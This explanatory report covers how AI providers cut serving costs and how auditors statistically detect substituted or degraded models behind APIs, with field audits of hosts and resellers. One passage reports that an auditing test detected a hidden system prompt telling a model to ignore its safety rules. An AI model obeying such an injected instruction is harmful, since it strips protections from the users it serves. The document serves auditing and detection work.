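Many current models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, but only a few of them process each token. Such a model computes quickly but needs memory for all its experts, so it is tempting to remove some. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) tested this in *Prune, Don't Merge* on five tasks from Hostinger, the web-hosting company where they work. Qwen3-30B, one such model, has 128 experts per layer, uses 8 of them for each token, and takes up 61 GB.

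| Task | Original score | A quarter of experts removed | Half removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting mentions of colours and fonts | 98.8 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Sorting products into categories | 81.7 | 80.7 | 75.0 |
| Short descriptions of web domains | 93.5 | 80.5 | 71.3 |
| Marketing email templates | 70.2 | 71.1 | 45.2 |

Performance held up on sorting and labelling but fell on writing. About 90–95% of each significant loss on emails came from format failures, such as broken layouts, unreadable data files and text that never stopped. Many of the failed domain descriptions in other languages began with an English phrase copied from the instructions. Customers who feed answers into their own software would notice such failures quickly, though they would probably blame the prompt before the provider.

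### Sending some requests to a cheaper model

A router can save money by sending some requests to a cheap model, leaving the expensive model unchanged. For each request, it estimates how likely the cheap model is to answer about as well as the expensive one, and it uses the cheap model if that estimate is above a chosen threshold. The router is usually trained on past requests for which someone has graded both models' answers.

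According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), the company priced its small model Luna 80% below the flagship Sol. If serving costs have the same ratio, 60% of requests go to Luna, and all requests are the same length, the average cost per request is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 of what it would be with Sol alone, a saving of 48%. If the hard requests, which stay with Sol, use twice as many tokens as the easy ones, the saving falls to 34%.

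A cascade sends every request to the cheap model first, then passes it to the expensive one if the answer looks poor. If the cheap model costs 20% as much as the expensive one and 40% of requests move up, the average cost is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 of the expensive model's, a saving of 40%. The provider gives up some of the saving, and some speed on hard requests, to see an answer before deciding whether to use the expensive model.

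Routing's effect on quality depends on the router's mistakes. If the cheap model receives 60% of requests and does noticeably worse on one in twenty of them, 3% of all answers get worse. Some kinds of question will be affected more than others. A question about when an obscure journal began publication is short and looks easy, but Li found that small models fail on questions of this kind. The provider can also easily move the threshold. Raising the cheap model's share from 60% to 80% during a busy hour increases the saving from 48% to 64% without any change to the price list.

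Buyers may notice that speed and style vary from one request to the next, but they can't easily infer what share of requests goes to the substitute model. In their paper on IRIS, Zhang and colleagues assume that every request is equally likely to go to the substitute. This assumption fails if a router sorts requests by difficulty, because the share of short test questions it sends to the substitute may be quite different from the share of real work.

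### Less reasoning, less context, shorter answers

Cutting reasoning effort saves work roughly in proportion to the tokens the model doesn't produce. A model that stops at 4,000 tokens instead of 10,000 generates 60% fewer tokens and keeps a smaller cache. The curves that Sreenivas and Larson fitted suggest that early cuts reduce accuracy in mathematics only slightly. Reasoning also helps models recall simple facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that leading models had stored 95–98% of the facts tested but failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering directly. With reasoning, the failure rate fell to 11–12%. A provider that shortens reasoning might therefore make a model look less knowledgeable without changing its weights.

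Buyers are more likely to notice this cut than most others because programming interfaces commonly report how many reasoning tokens a request used. But a falling count can also mean the model has improved. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5.6 to take a more direct path through a task. Buyers also have to rely on the provider for the count.

Context truncation limits how much earlier text the model can use. The provider may keep only the most recent part of a conversation, or delete stored keys and values that seem unimportant. In the 70-billion-weight example, keeping the last 20,000 tokens of a 100,000-token conversation shrinks the cache from 33 GB to under 7 GB. This doesn't affect answers that depend only on recent text, but a customer who asks about a clause on the first page gets a guess or no answer. A buyer can test for truncation by mentioning a detail early in a conversation and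 asking for it much later.

Some truncation barely changes the output. Song calculated that a provider running Qwen3-4B could skip 12–15% of the computation on texts of 4,000 tokens, and 34–55% at 16,000 to 32,000, while changing the output no more than ordinary rounding does. This assumes perfect knowledge of which stored tokens barely affect the result, which real systems have to guess. Truncation can also be open and reversible. OpenAI's coding tool Codex cuts the output of any one tool to 10,000 tokens by default, but the model can request a different limit.

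A provider can also save money by using the system prompt to tell the model to be brief or to use fewer tools. Shortening a typical answer from 1,000 tokens to 600 cuts the number of tokens generated by 40%. Customers can notice that answers are shorter without seeing the instruction that caused it. Since shorter answers are often better, length alone is little evidence that quality has dropped.

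### Savings that leave the answers alone

Some cost cuts don't change the probabilities of different answers, at least in principle. Engineers call these lossless and the cuts described so far lossy.

Speculative decoding is the main lossless method. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes little longer than producing a single token. The checking rule preserves the large model's output distribution. The large model accepts each proposed token with a probability equal to its own probability for that token divided by the draft model's, or always if the ratio exceeds 1. If it rejects a token, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the draft model did.

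Suppose the large model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, while the draft model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The draft model proposes A 80% of the time, and the large model accepts three-quarters of those proposals, so A appears 60% of the time. The draft model proposes B the other 20% of the time, and the large model always accepts it. The large model also outputs B whenever it rejects A, which happens 20% of the time, so B appears 40% of the time in total. The output has exactly the large model's probabilities regardless of the draft model's quality, which affects only how much time is saved. OpenAI reports that improving the draft model for GPT-5.6 raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%.

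If the provider skips the check, however, the customer pays the large model's price for the draft model's text. The customer sees fast responses either way. Song lists skipping the check among the likely cheats.

Caching also has lossless and lossy forms. When many requests begin with the same instructions, the provider can compute the keys and values for that opening once and reuse them without changing the answer. Codex adds new material only at the end of a conversation so that the earlier part stays reusable. Returning the stored answer to a similar earlier question is lossy, because the new question may differ in a detail that matters. Even replaying a stored answer to an identical question removes variation, so a customer who asks five times to see a range of answers gets the same one each time.

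Better software and scheduling save money too. OpenAI says rewriting the low-level code that runs GPT-5.6 cut its serving costs by 20%. Such rewrites may alter the order in which numbers are added and so change individual words, as in the Feynman experiment, but they shouldn't make answers systematically worse.

### How an average hides changed answers

Providers usually defend lossy cost-cutting methods with benchmark averages, but an average can stay nearly the same while many answers change. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. After compression, it gets 60 of those wrong but gets 50 right that it used to miss. The score falls from 70% to 69%, while 110 answers have switched between right and wrong.

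*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) named these switches "flips" and found them in up to 13.6% of answers, even where accuracy hardly changed. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, while the median share of flipped answers was 12%. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Recent compressed models from one vendor flipped a median of only 4.8% of answers, but the ratio of flips to net change in accuracy was still about five to one. People chose which comparisons to publish, so these results may not represent compressed models in general.

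Many of the flips probably occur where the model scored two answers almost equally, so a small rounding error can change which one it gives. Some flips correct a wrong answer, so a customer asking random questions might lose nothing on average. But a business that tested a model on its own forty standard tasks and built a product around the results has good reason to care, because the improvements may be on questions it never asks.

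Flips also make it expensive to show that two models perform equally well. If a share *c* of answers flips and the tester wants to confirm that accuracy differs by no more than a margin *m*, Singh's formula requires roughly

*n* = 6.18 × *c* / *m*²

questions, for an 80% chance of confirming it when the true difference is zero. With 12% flipped and a margin of two points, that is about 1,855 questions, and a one-point margin needs four times as many. Many published tests are smaller. About 71% of the comparisons Singh collected could neither confirm equality within two points nor detect a difference. Singh also examined 16 published claims, from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation, that a compressed model was as good as its original. None of them stated in advance how large a difference would have counted as a failure.

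Averages hide even more when they cover the wrong kind of task. Rasymas and Kvedaras compared removing experts (pruning) with merging them. On standard benchmarks, the two methods had scored within a point of each other for the same model. On Hostinger's writing tasks, after each method cut the number of experts by a quarter, the pruned model kept 94% of the original's quality and the merged model kept 63%.

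## Statistical tests for a substituted model

An auditor who collects enough answers can measure changes that don't show up in a benchmark average. Researchers have developed several kinds of test based on this idea.

If ε is the share of requests that a substitute answers, the mixture that Cai and colleagues use for a diluted service becomes

*Q* = (1 − ε)*P* + ε*R*.

Here *P* and *R* are the distributions of answers from the model sold and from the substitute, and ε ranges from 0 for honest service to 1 for full substitution. The auditor has to decide from the returned text whether ε is greater than zero, usually without knowing *R*.

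A test is a rule for deciding, from a batch of answers, whether to flag an endpoint. Its false-alarm rate is how often it flags an endpoint that serves the advertised model, and its power is how often it flags one that serves a substitute. Power depends on the substitute, ε and the number of requests, so a figure for power is hard to interpret without all three. Auditors usually fix the false-alarm rate first, often at 5%, and then look for the most powerful test that stays within it.

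Even a 5% false-alarm rate can be too high for screening a whole market. Suppose an auditor tests 200 endpoints, 10 of which serve a substituted model, using a test with 80% power. The auditor would correctly flag 8 endpoints and wrongly flag 9 or 10, so more than half the flags would be wrong. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and the same power, about four in five would be correct.

### Comparing two sets of answers

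The most direct approach is to send the same prompts to the suspect endpoint and to a trusted one, and check whether the two sets of answers look alike. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the likeness of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token. This count is the test's kernel, the statistical term for a measure of similarity. The distance between the two sets is then

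average likeness within the trusted set + average likeness within the suspect set − 2 × average likeness across the sets.

Suppose two trusted answers agree at 30 positions on average, two suspect answers agree at 34, and a trusted and a suspect answer agree at 28. The distance is 30 + 34 − 2 × 28 = 8. If the trusted and suspect answers came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

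To judge whether a distance of 8 is large, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a distance of 8 or more, the auditor flags the endpoint. The test doesn't require weights or log probabilities. The trusted answers can come from a local copy or a developer's official endpoint.

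Gao and colleagues tested the method on simulated substitutions, using 25 prompts with ten answers to each. Commercial endpoints often return text rather than tokens, so the auditor must compare characters, which weakens the test. With Llama-3.1 8B as the advertised model, the test detected a 4-bit copy and models from unrelated families every time. It detected the larger Llama-3.1 70B 75% of the time and an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time, barely more often than it would flag an endpoint serving the unaltered model.

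The comparison also detects differences unrelated to the model. One host's software dropped the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character by one position, and the test flagged that endpoint every time. When researchers restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint 21% of the time.

### Scoring answers with a local copy

For an open-weight model, the auditor can not only compare texts but also use a local copy to calculate how probable each token of a remote answer was. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities so that they need only one request per prompt.

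At each position in an answer, the local copy ranks every token in the vocabulary from most to least likely, with the most likely at rank 1. The answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so an answer with many unlikely tokens scores high. The local copy also generates 100 answers to the same prompt, and the auditor compares their scores with the remote answer's. If the remote answer scores higher than 73 of them, its percentile is 0.73. When both endpoints run the same model, every percentile is equally likely, so the percentiles from 100 prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many bunch together, the auditor flags the remote endpoint.

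Zhu and colleagues report power averaged over all shares ε from 0 to 1. Their test scored 0.64 against a 4-bit copy of a small Llama model, the same as a test that missed every share below 36% and caught every share above it. Against 4-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma models, it scored 0.59 and 0.39. Against 8-bit copies it scored between 0.05 and 0.13, and 0.05 amounts to no detection because the test also flags 5% of endpoints serving the original model. It was much better at detecting a hidden system prompt with instructions to ignore the model's safety rules, scoring 0.86 to 0.90.

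An honest host's outputs also differ from those of the auditor's local copy, because hosts choose their own temperature, exclude unlikely tokens, penalise repetition or add a default system prompt. They rarely document these settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that such settings shift all the answers in a batch a little, while dilution leaves most answers untouched and adds a few that are very odd.

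Their test first measures how surprising each answer is. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability. From each token's surprisal, the auditor subtracts the model's average surprisal at that position, then adds up the differences over the answer and divides by the standard deviation. An answer that scores 3 is three standard deviations more surprising than the model's own text usually is. The auditor then looks for the single temperature at which the batch's scores average about zero, which cancels most of the effect of the host's settings. Finally, the auditor counts the answers that still score above 3.

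The auditor sets the limit on that count by simulation, generating honest batches locally under 16 to 19 plausible settings and taking the highest limit that any setting requires for a 5% false-alarm rate. For batches of 200, the limits were between 5 and 8 odd answers. If the scores followed a bell curve exactly, an honest batch would contain only 0.27 such answers on average, so honest settings clearly produce some outliers too. When a host substitutes 10% of requests, the substitute writes about 20 of the 200 answers. With a limit of 7, roughly 40% of those must look odd before the auditor flags the host.

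Power at ε = 0.1 was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute, advertised model and type of request. Mei and colleagues also measured false alarm rates on 26 real endpoints instead of relying on simulation, and no endpoint's rate exceeded 6.9%. However, they classed these endpoints as honest from the hosts' own descriptions and a short check that the temperature setting worked. If an endpoint was serving a substitute and the test failed to flag it, the result would have counted as a success.

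### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Methods that need a local copy of a model don't work on closed models. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses factual questions instead. Most models answer common questions correctly, and a model's answers to the most obscure ones vary from one attempt to the next. The method relies on questions between these extremes, which one model answers consistently but other models often answer differently. The answer doesn't have to be right. If a model always dates the founding of a minor journal to 1887 when the true year is 1891, that mistake identifies it better than a correct answer would.

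The auditor has the official endpoint propose thousands of obscure numerical facts, asks about each one several times under different settings, and keeps those with a stable answer. This left between 105 and 681 questions per model. The auditor then asks the official endpoint all of them again and counts the answers that contradict the earlier ones. If 5 of 300 do, the true rate could still be higher than the sample rate, so the test uses a 99% upper bound, about 4.3%. At that rate, an endpoint would produce 20 or more contradictions less than 5% of the time, so the auditor flags a suspect endpoint that produces at least 20.

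Full substitution is easy to catch this way. In one experiment with four models, the other models matched the stored answers only 44–79% of the time, which would mean at least 60 contradictions in 300. The researchers tried every swap among 16 commercial models. They caught all 155 swaps to a model in the same or a lower price class, and most of the swaps to a higher class. Dilution is harder to detect. If the substitute handled 10% of requests, it would produce only about 11 to 21 contradictions, usually too few, so the researchers test for dilution by asking every question twice more and comparing both rounds with the official endpoint's answers. In simulations, this test reached 95% power when a budget substitute handled 15–34% of requests, or when a substitute in the original's price class handled 22–55%.

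Fang and colleagues had no false alarms in 16 trials, or in another 28 with newer models. These 44 trials are still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. An audit of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model they tested, costs about $0.67 once the questions have been prepared.

### Random strings

Language models are bad at producing random output. A model asked for a random digit picks some digits more often than others, and which ones it picks most varies between models. Zhang and colleagues use this in IRIS, an audit for gateways. They prompt an endpoint for coin flips, digits or short sequences and describe each reply with 179 numbers, such as how often each symbol appears and how long the runs are. A classifier trained on replies from known models then estimates the probability that the advertised model wrote the reply. If that probability is low enough, the reply counts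 as a "tell".

Counting tells also gives an estimate of ε. If a share *f* of the endpoint's replies are tells, compared with a share *a* for the genuine model and *q* for the substitute, then

ε ≈ (*f* − *a*) / (*q* − *a*).

With 20 tells in 80 replies, *a* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.70, the estimated share of replies from the substitute is (0.25 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05), or 31%. In tests on mixtures of real replies from 17 commercial and open models, the estimates were off by about 0.04. The auditor needs examples from the substitute to know *q*. Without them, the test gives only a lower bound on the extent of dilution, but it can still detect it. Its power at ε = 0.3 fell only from 0.85 to 0.78 when the examples were missing.

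Those figures leave out 54 of the 272 ordered pairs that the 17 models form. Zhang and colleagues set these pairs aside because the two models' replies barely differed. If the test never detected a substitution in any of them, its average power over all 272 pairs would be 0.68.

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) fingerprinted 165 models from one-token answers in four languages, for under $35. With about 120 such requests per check, the false-alarm and missed-substitution rates were both 10.6%. Using the full set of questions lowered both to 7.3%. These error rates make the method better suited to choosing which endpoints to investigate further than to accusing a provider of substitution.

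### How many requests an audit needs

The simplest possible rule is to flag an endpoint as soon as one tell appears. Zhang and colleagues work out what this costs. If a share *q* of the substitute's answers are tells, each request has a chance of at least ε*q* of producing one. The chance that *m* requests produce none is at most (1 − ε*q*)*ᵐ*, which is less than exp(−ε*qm*). Setting this equal to δ, the chance of a miss that the auditor will accept, gives

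*m* = ln(1/δ) / (ε*q*).

With ε = 0.1, *q* = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, the auditor needs 3.0/0.03, or about 100 requests. With ε = 0.01, the number rises to about 1,000.

The formula ignores false alarms. If 1% of the genuine model's answers also look like tells, an endpoint serving that model has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 100 requests. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, no more than about one genuine answer in 2,000 can look like a tell in an audit of 100 requests, or one in 20,000 in an audit of 1,000. Confirming even the one-in-2,000 limit takes thousands of answers from the genuine model.

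When an honest endpoint produces tells more often, the auditor has to count tells and flag the endpoint only if there are too many. The number of requests needed then grows roughly with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. The table keeps *q* = 0.3, a 5% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and its last column uses a standard approximation.

| Share of requests substituted | Requests needed if honest answers are never tells | Requests needed if 5% of honest answers are tells |
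|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34 | about 145 |
| 10% | 100 | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | about 84,000 |

A provider that dilutes 1% of its traffic is therefore almost impossible to catch from text if answers from the advertised model often look odd, but it also gains little. The hypothetical host that saved $50,000 a month by diluting 20% of requests would save $2,500 by diluting 1%, compared with a profit of $400,000 without any dilution.

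A test doesn't need high power to deter cheating, either. A 1–4% monthly chance of being caught would be enough to deter that host. A monthly audit with 30% power would create a far higher chance, as long as customers heard about the result and believed it. Whether they believe it depends mostly on the false-alarm rate.

### Tracking one endpoint over time

An auditor without a trusted reference can compare an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens. These values vary between requests even when nothing has changed, so the auditor averages several readings from each period. The test statistic is the average gap between the old and new values, and randomly reshuffling the readings between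 periods shows whether that gap is larger than chance would produce.

The researchers tried this on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. They measured AUC, the chance that an altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their method had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the method of Gao and colleagues, and could often detect a single step of extra training. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. But the researchers' method needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned them.

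Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get almost the same sensitivity from text alone. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely reply. At a very low temperature, a tiny change in the model breaks the tie. Suppose two tokens both have a raw score of 2.00, and an update raises one to 2.02. That token's probability rises from 50% to 50.5% at temperature 1, too small a change to notice, but to 88% at temperature 0.01.

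To find such prompts, the auditor sends many short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one reply. This worked on up to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The auditor then samples each chosen prompt 50 times as a baseline and a few times at each later check. A single prompt would give too many false alarms, because when two replies are equally likely, three samples all agree a quarter of the time by chance. Averaging over five prompts reduces the number of false alarms.

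Neither method identifies what changed. New hardware or an improvement can trigger an alarm as easily as a smaller model can. If the provider was already degrading the service when tracking began, the baseline is itself degraded and neither method will detect the problem. Both methods also use only the start of a reply. A provider might shorten its answers without changing the first token, and flat-fee providers have a reason to do so.

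The next table compares the methods. It gives AUC for the two tracking methods because their papers do not report power at a fixed false-alarm rate.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Requests to the suspect | False alarms | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from a trusted copy or endpoint | 250 | 5% by design | Median 77% against quantized and watermarked copies, comparing tokens |
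| Zhu and colleagues | The weights | 100 | 5% by design | 39–64% against 4-bit copies, averaged over all ε |
| Mei and colleagues | The weights | 200 | At most 6.9% on any of 26 endpoints | Median 99% at ε = 0.1 |
| Fang and colleagues | An official endpoint | 105–681 questions, sent in batches | 0 of 44 trials | 155 of 155 at ε = 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues (IRIS) | Answers from the genuine model and likely substitutes | 80 | 1.7% | 85% at ε = 0.3, on 218 of 272 pairs |
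| *One Token Is Enough* | Earlier answers from the genuine model | About 120 | 10.6% | 89.4% at ε = 1 |
| Chauvin and colleagues (log probabilities) | Log probabilities and the endpoint's own past | 10 per check | – | AUC 0.915 |
| Chauvin and colleagues (border inputs) | The endpoint's own past | 15 per check | – | AUC 0.90 |

The rows are not a ranking, because each paper chose its own models and conditions. Where the papers compare methods directly, each paper's own method usually does best. IRIS has a false-alarm rate of 1.7% in its own paper, but it raised 4 false alarms when Fang and colleagues ran it on their 16 models. When Mei and colleagues required adapted versions of the two older tests to tolerate the same range of honest settings as their own test, the adapted versions had no power at ε = 0.1.

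### What the tests still miss

In 2025 Cai and colleagues were pessimistic about detecting a substituted model from its text alone. They trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its 8-bit copies, and accuracy stayed between 49% and 52%, about chance. When an 8-bit copy handled 20% of requests to a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the test of Gao and colleagues flagged the endpoint about 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate. Benchmarks did not help either, since Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. Even at temperature zero, commercial endpoints never exactly reproduced a local copy's text in 100 attempts. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method was both widely applicable and reliable against a determined provider.

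The 2026 results look much better, mostly because they concern a different kind of cheating. Fang, Zhang and Mei and their colleagues mainly tested swaps to another model, while Cai and colleagues concentrated on compressed copies of the same one. Classifiers of the kind that failed on 8-bit copies had already told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Pessimism about detection is still justified for 8-bit quantization, but the newer tests have made it outdated for swaps between clearly different models. Missing an 8-bit copy matters less to most buyers, since it usually answers almost as well as the original. The 4-bit copies are more worrying, and the tests detect them only some of the time.

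Close relatives of the advertised model are hard to detect for the same reason as compressed copies. The more alike *P* and *R* are, the fewer of the substitute's answers are tells. If *q* falls from 0.3 to 0.03, the simple formula requires 1,000 requests at ε = 0.1 instead of 100. The hardest substitute that Mei and colleagues tried was the previous release of the same model, Qwen3.6-27B in place of Qwen3.8-27B. On short answers, power at ε = 0.1 was 0.33 or 0.42, depending on the supplier of the old release. On longer answers, it was 0.69 for one supplier and zero for the other. For the second supplier, it never rose above 0.07, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the traffic substituted. A host would save little computing with this swap, because both releases have 27 billion weights. The smaller and cheaper relatives were easier to detect, with power between 0.73 and 1.

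Legitimate differences in settings are harder to handle, because tolerating them reduces a test's power. Fang and colleagues ran endpoints serving the claimed model under six ordinary configurations, with different temperatures, role instructions and added documents. Gao and colleagues' test, calibrated on a different configuration, flagged 29 of 30. Fang and colleagues' own test flagged none, presumably because such settings affect a model's recall of an obscure date less than they affect its choice of words. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of their list of acceptable settings, their test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits.

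Someone therefore has to decide which settings count as honest, and that choice can let real degradation pass. Mei and colleagues' list includes 8-bit and some 4-bit weights, so their test passes compression that a buyer might well object to. If the provider never said which precision it was selling, the auditor has no agreed *P* to test against.

Published power figures also assume, for the most part, that the provider has not adapted its behaviour to the test.

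For closed models, the only reference is the developer's official endpoint, which doesn't help if the developer is suspected of substituting the model. The only one of these methods that still works is tracking the endpoint over time, and it detects only changes since the first measurement. None of these tests would reveal that a company had served a weaker model than the one it sold since launch day.

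## What hosts and resellers were found to deliver

Since 2024, several groups have run such tests on services that anyone can buy. Most found many endpoints that differed from the reference, and some found losses that would matter to customers. It is much harder to tell how many of these differences were due to cheating.

### Hosts of open-weight models

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints at which nine hosts, including Amazon and Microsoft, offered four Llama models. They compared each endpoint's answers with those from Meta's released weights, for less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11 endpoints. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, one or two flags would be expected if all 31 endpoints served Meta's weights unchanged, so most of the 11 probably reflected real differences. Some endpoints' answers differed more from those of Meta's weights than an entirely different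 model's would have. But a missing space at the start of each answer can also trigger a flag in this test, and the results are more than two years old.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a smaller check of four hosts serving Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's output stayed close to that of a trusted 16-bit copy, as its advertised configuration implied. Output from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Heavy quantization could explain the divergence, but so could a harmless difference in the chat template, the fixed text that a host's software puts around each message.

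The IRIS audit compared hosts with one another instead of with a reference. Zhang and colleagues took three open-weight models that several hosts sell through OpenRouter, directed each request to a named host and collected 1,906 replies to their random-string prompts. A classifier could tell two hosts' replies apart for 14 of the 15 pairs that offered the same model. The exception was a pair of hosts running Llama-3.3-70B at 16 bits. DeepInfra's 4-bit copy of a DeepSeek model was easy to distinguish from its two rivals, with an AUC of 0.97. Precision doesn't explain every difference, because two hosts that both advertised 8-bit copies of Mistral Nemo were perfectly distinguishable. Mistral's own endpoint also differed from those of all three other hosts.

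The finding that 14 of the 15 pairs differed is limited evidence against the hosts. The pairs come from only 11 endpoints, so one unusual endpoint can make three pairs differ. Without a trusted reference, the audit also can't show which host in a pair is closer to the original. Most of the hosts had stated their precision on OpenRouter, so a customer who looked could have known that DeepInfra was selling a 4-bit copy.

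Ordinary users might not notice such differences either. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the ordinary prose answers that Gao's team had collected, and it picked the right host out of nine 9% to 13% of the time, about as often as a random guess. These audits show that hosts regularly sell measurably different services under the same model name, but they provide little evidence that hosts secretly sell something much worse than they advertise.

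### Who resells closed models

The resale market is less orderly. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) examined 428 services that forward requests to AI models. They bought access to 28 on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They were looking for theft and tampering, so they didn't measure how often services substituted models, but their work shows one possible source of cheap access. In one experiment, a leaked OpenAI key was used to generate 100 million tokens of GPT-5.4. A reseller with a key like that could sell the genuine model for very little, so a low price doesn't prove that the model is fake.

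Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind IRIS, found 17 resellers by searching the code published with research papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and only one had a valid company registration. Eleven were built on open-source reselling software, mostly one program and its offshoot. Four had shut down by the time the team finished its paper.

### Three resellers examined closely

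Between September and December 2025, the team bought eight models from each of three popular resellers, which it calls A, E and H. To identify the models, it used LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions to a model and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the model being sold.

| Model sold | Reseller | Nearest match | Compared with the model sold |
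|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B | Much weaker |
| GPT-4o mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B | Weaker |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B | Weaker |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat | Skips the reasoning |
| GPT-4o mini | A | GPT-4o | Larger |
| GPT-5 mini | H | GPT-5 | Larger |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A and E | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Newer |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3 (March release) | Same line of models |

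When the researchers ran LLMmap on endpoints they had built, it wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones. At that rate, a test of 24 endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average. The real rate may be higher, because resellers can add instructions or use settings that the researchers' own endpoints didn't have. In five of the 11 mismatches, LLMmap identified a larger, newer or closely related model. A reseller has little reason to give GPT-4o to customers who paid for GPT-4o mini, so LLMmap probably got some of these wrong.

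The most striking match, GLM-4-9B (a model with 9 billion weights) sold as GPT-5, is probably wrong. These two resellers' services scored only 2 to 8 points lower than OpenAI's on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4-9B, solved just 3% of the same problems when the researchers tested it. Even so, the resellers may well have used something other than the official GPT-5 service.

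The case against reseller H over GPT-4o mini is stronger. Its answers were closest to Qwen2.5-7B's, Gao and colleagues' test also distinguished them from OpenAI's, and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell sharply. A swap to Qwen would explain that drop, since the genuine GPT-4o mini solved 14% of the problems and Qwen 3%. The two models score almost the same on graduate-level science questions, at 45% and 43%, so a customer who tested with those would not have noticed a swap. Reseller H charged 9% more than OpenAI for this endpoint.

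The largest losses on medical and legal questions occurred at endpoints that passed the fingerprint check. On MedQA, which uses US medical licensing exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Through the resellers, it also lost 40 to 43 points on a test of legal reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers were serving the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or cut short. But the three MedQA losses are within a point of each other, and three separate businesses are unlikely to have deliberately degraded the model by the same amount. A shared supplier or a default setting in shared software seems more likely. Nobody has established the cause.

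Reseller A's endpoint for Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed the fingerprint check. It passed Gao and colleagues' test on the AIME problems, yet its accuracy on those problems was 40 points below Google's. Its answers varied much less in length than Google's, as a cap on length would produce.

### Ten services compared with official endpoints

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten anonymised services that sell several developers' models through one interface. They asked each model 55 questions, five times each, and used classifiers trained on official answers to infer which model had replied. The GPT-5 classifier recognised 97% of OpenAI's own answers. Across the nine services that sold GPT-5, it recognised between 13% and 97% of answers, with four services below 75%.

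The researchers also held 25-turn conversations in which they gave the model a profession and a favourite toy, changed the toy halfway through, and asked about both at the end. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered both questions correctly in all five runs. The model at one service answered one question correctly in one run and the other in two. That service may have dropped the earlier part of the conversation to save tokens, or used a weaker model.

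There is reason to be cautious about these results because the response times the paper reports are suspiciously regular. For GPT-4o on mathematics questions, one service's fastest, median and slowest times are each 2.24 times OpenAI's, and another's are each half of OpenAI's. Separate measurements would almost never produce such uniform ratios. The problem may be confined to the timing data, but someone should repeat the study before anyone relies on its exact percentages.

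### Twenty resellers tested twice

The most recent field study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also has the most careful treatment of uncertainty. In October 2026, the researchers tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Ten charged less than the official price, nine charged about the same, and one charged more. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that it answers correctly but that at least two of three cheaper models usually miss. They asked each question five times and compared the reseller's accuracy with the official endpoint's, which was between 95% and 100%.

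In the first round, the researchers flagged 7 of the 10 low-price services and 2 of the other 10 for a difference on at least one model. A split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time if price made no difference (p = 0.07), which is suggestive but misses the usual 5% threshold. The sample also wasn't random, and the researchers enlarged it after seeing results from a pilot with four low-price services. Zhang and colleagues had found no link between price and lost accuracy at their three resellers, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule one out. Buyers have reason to test a low-price reseller, but they can't assume that an expensive one delivers the model unchanged.

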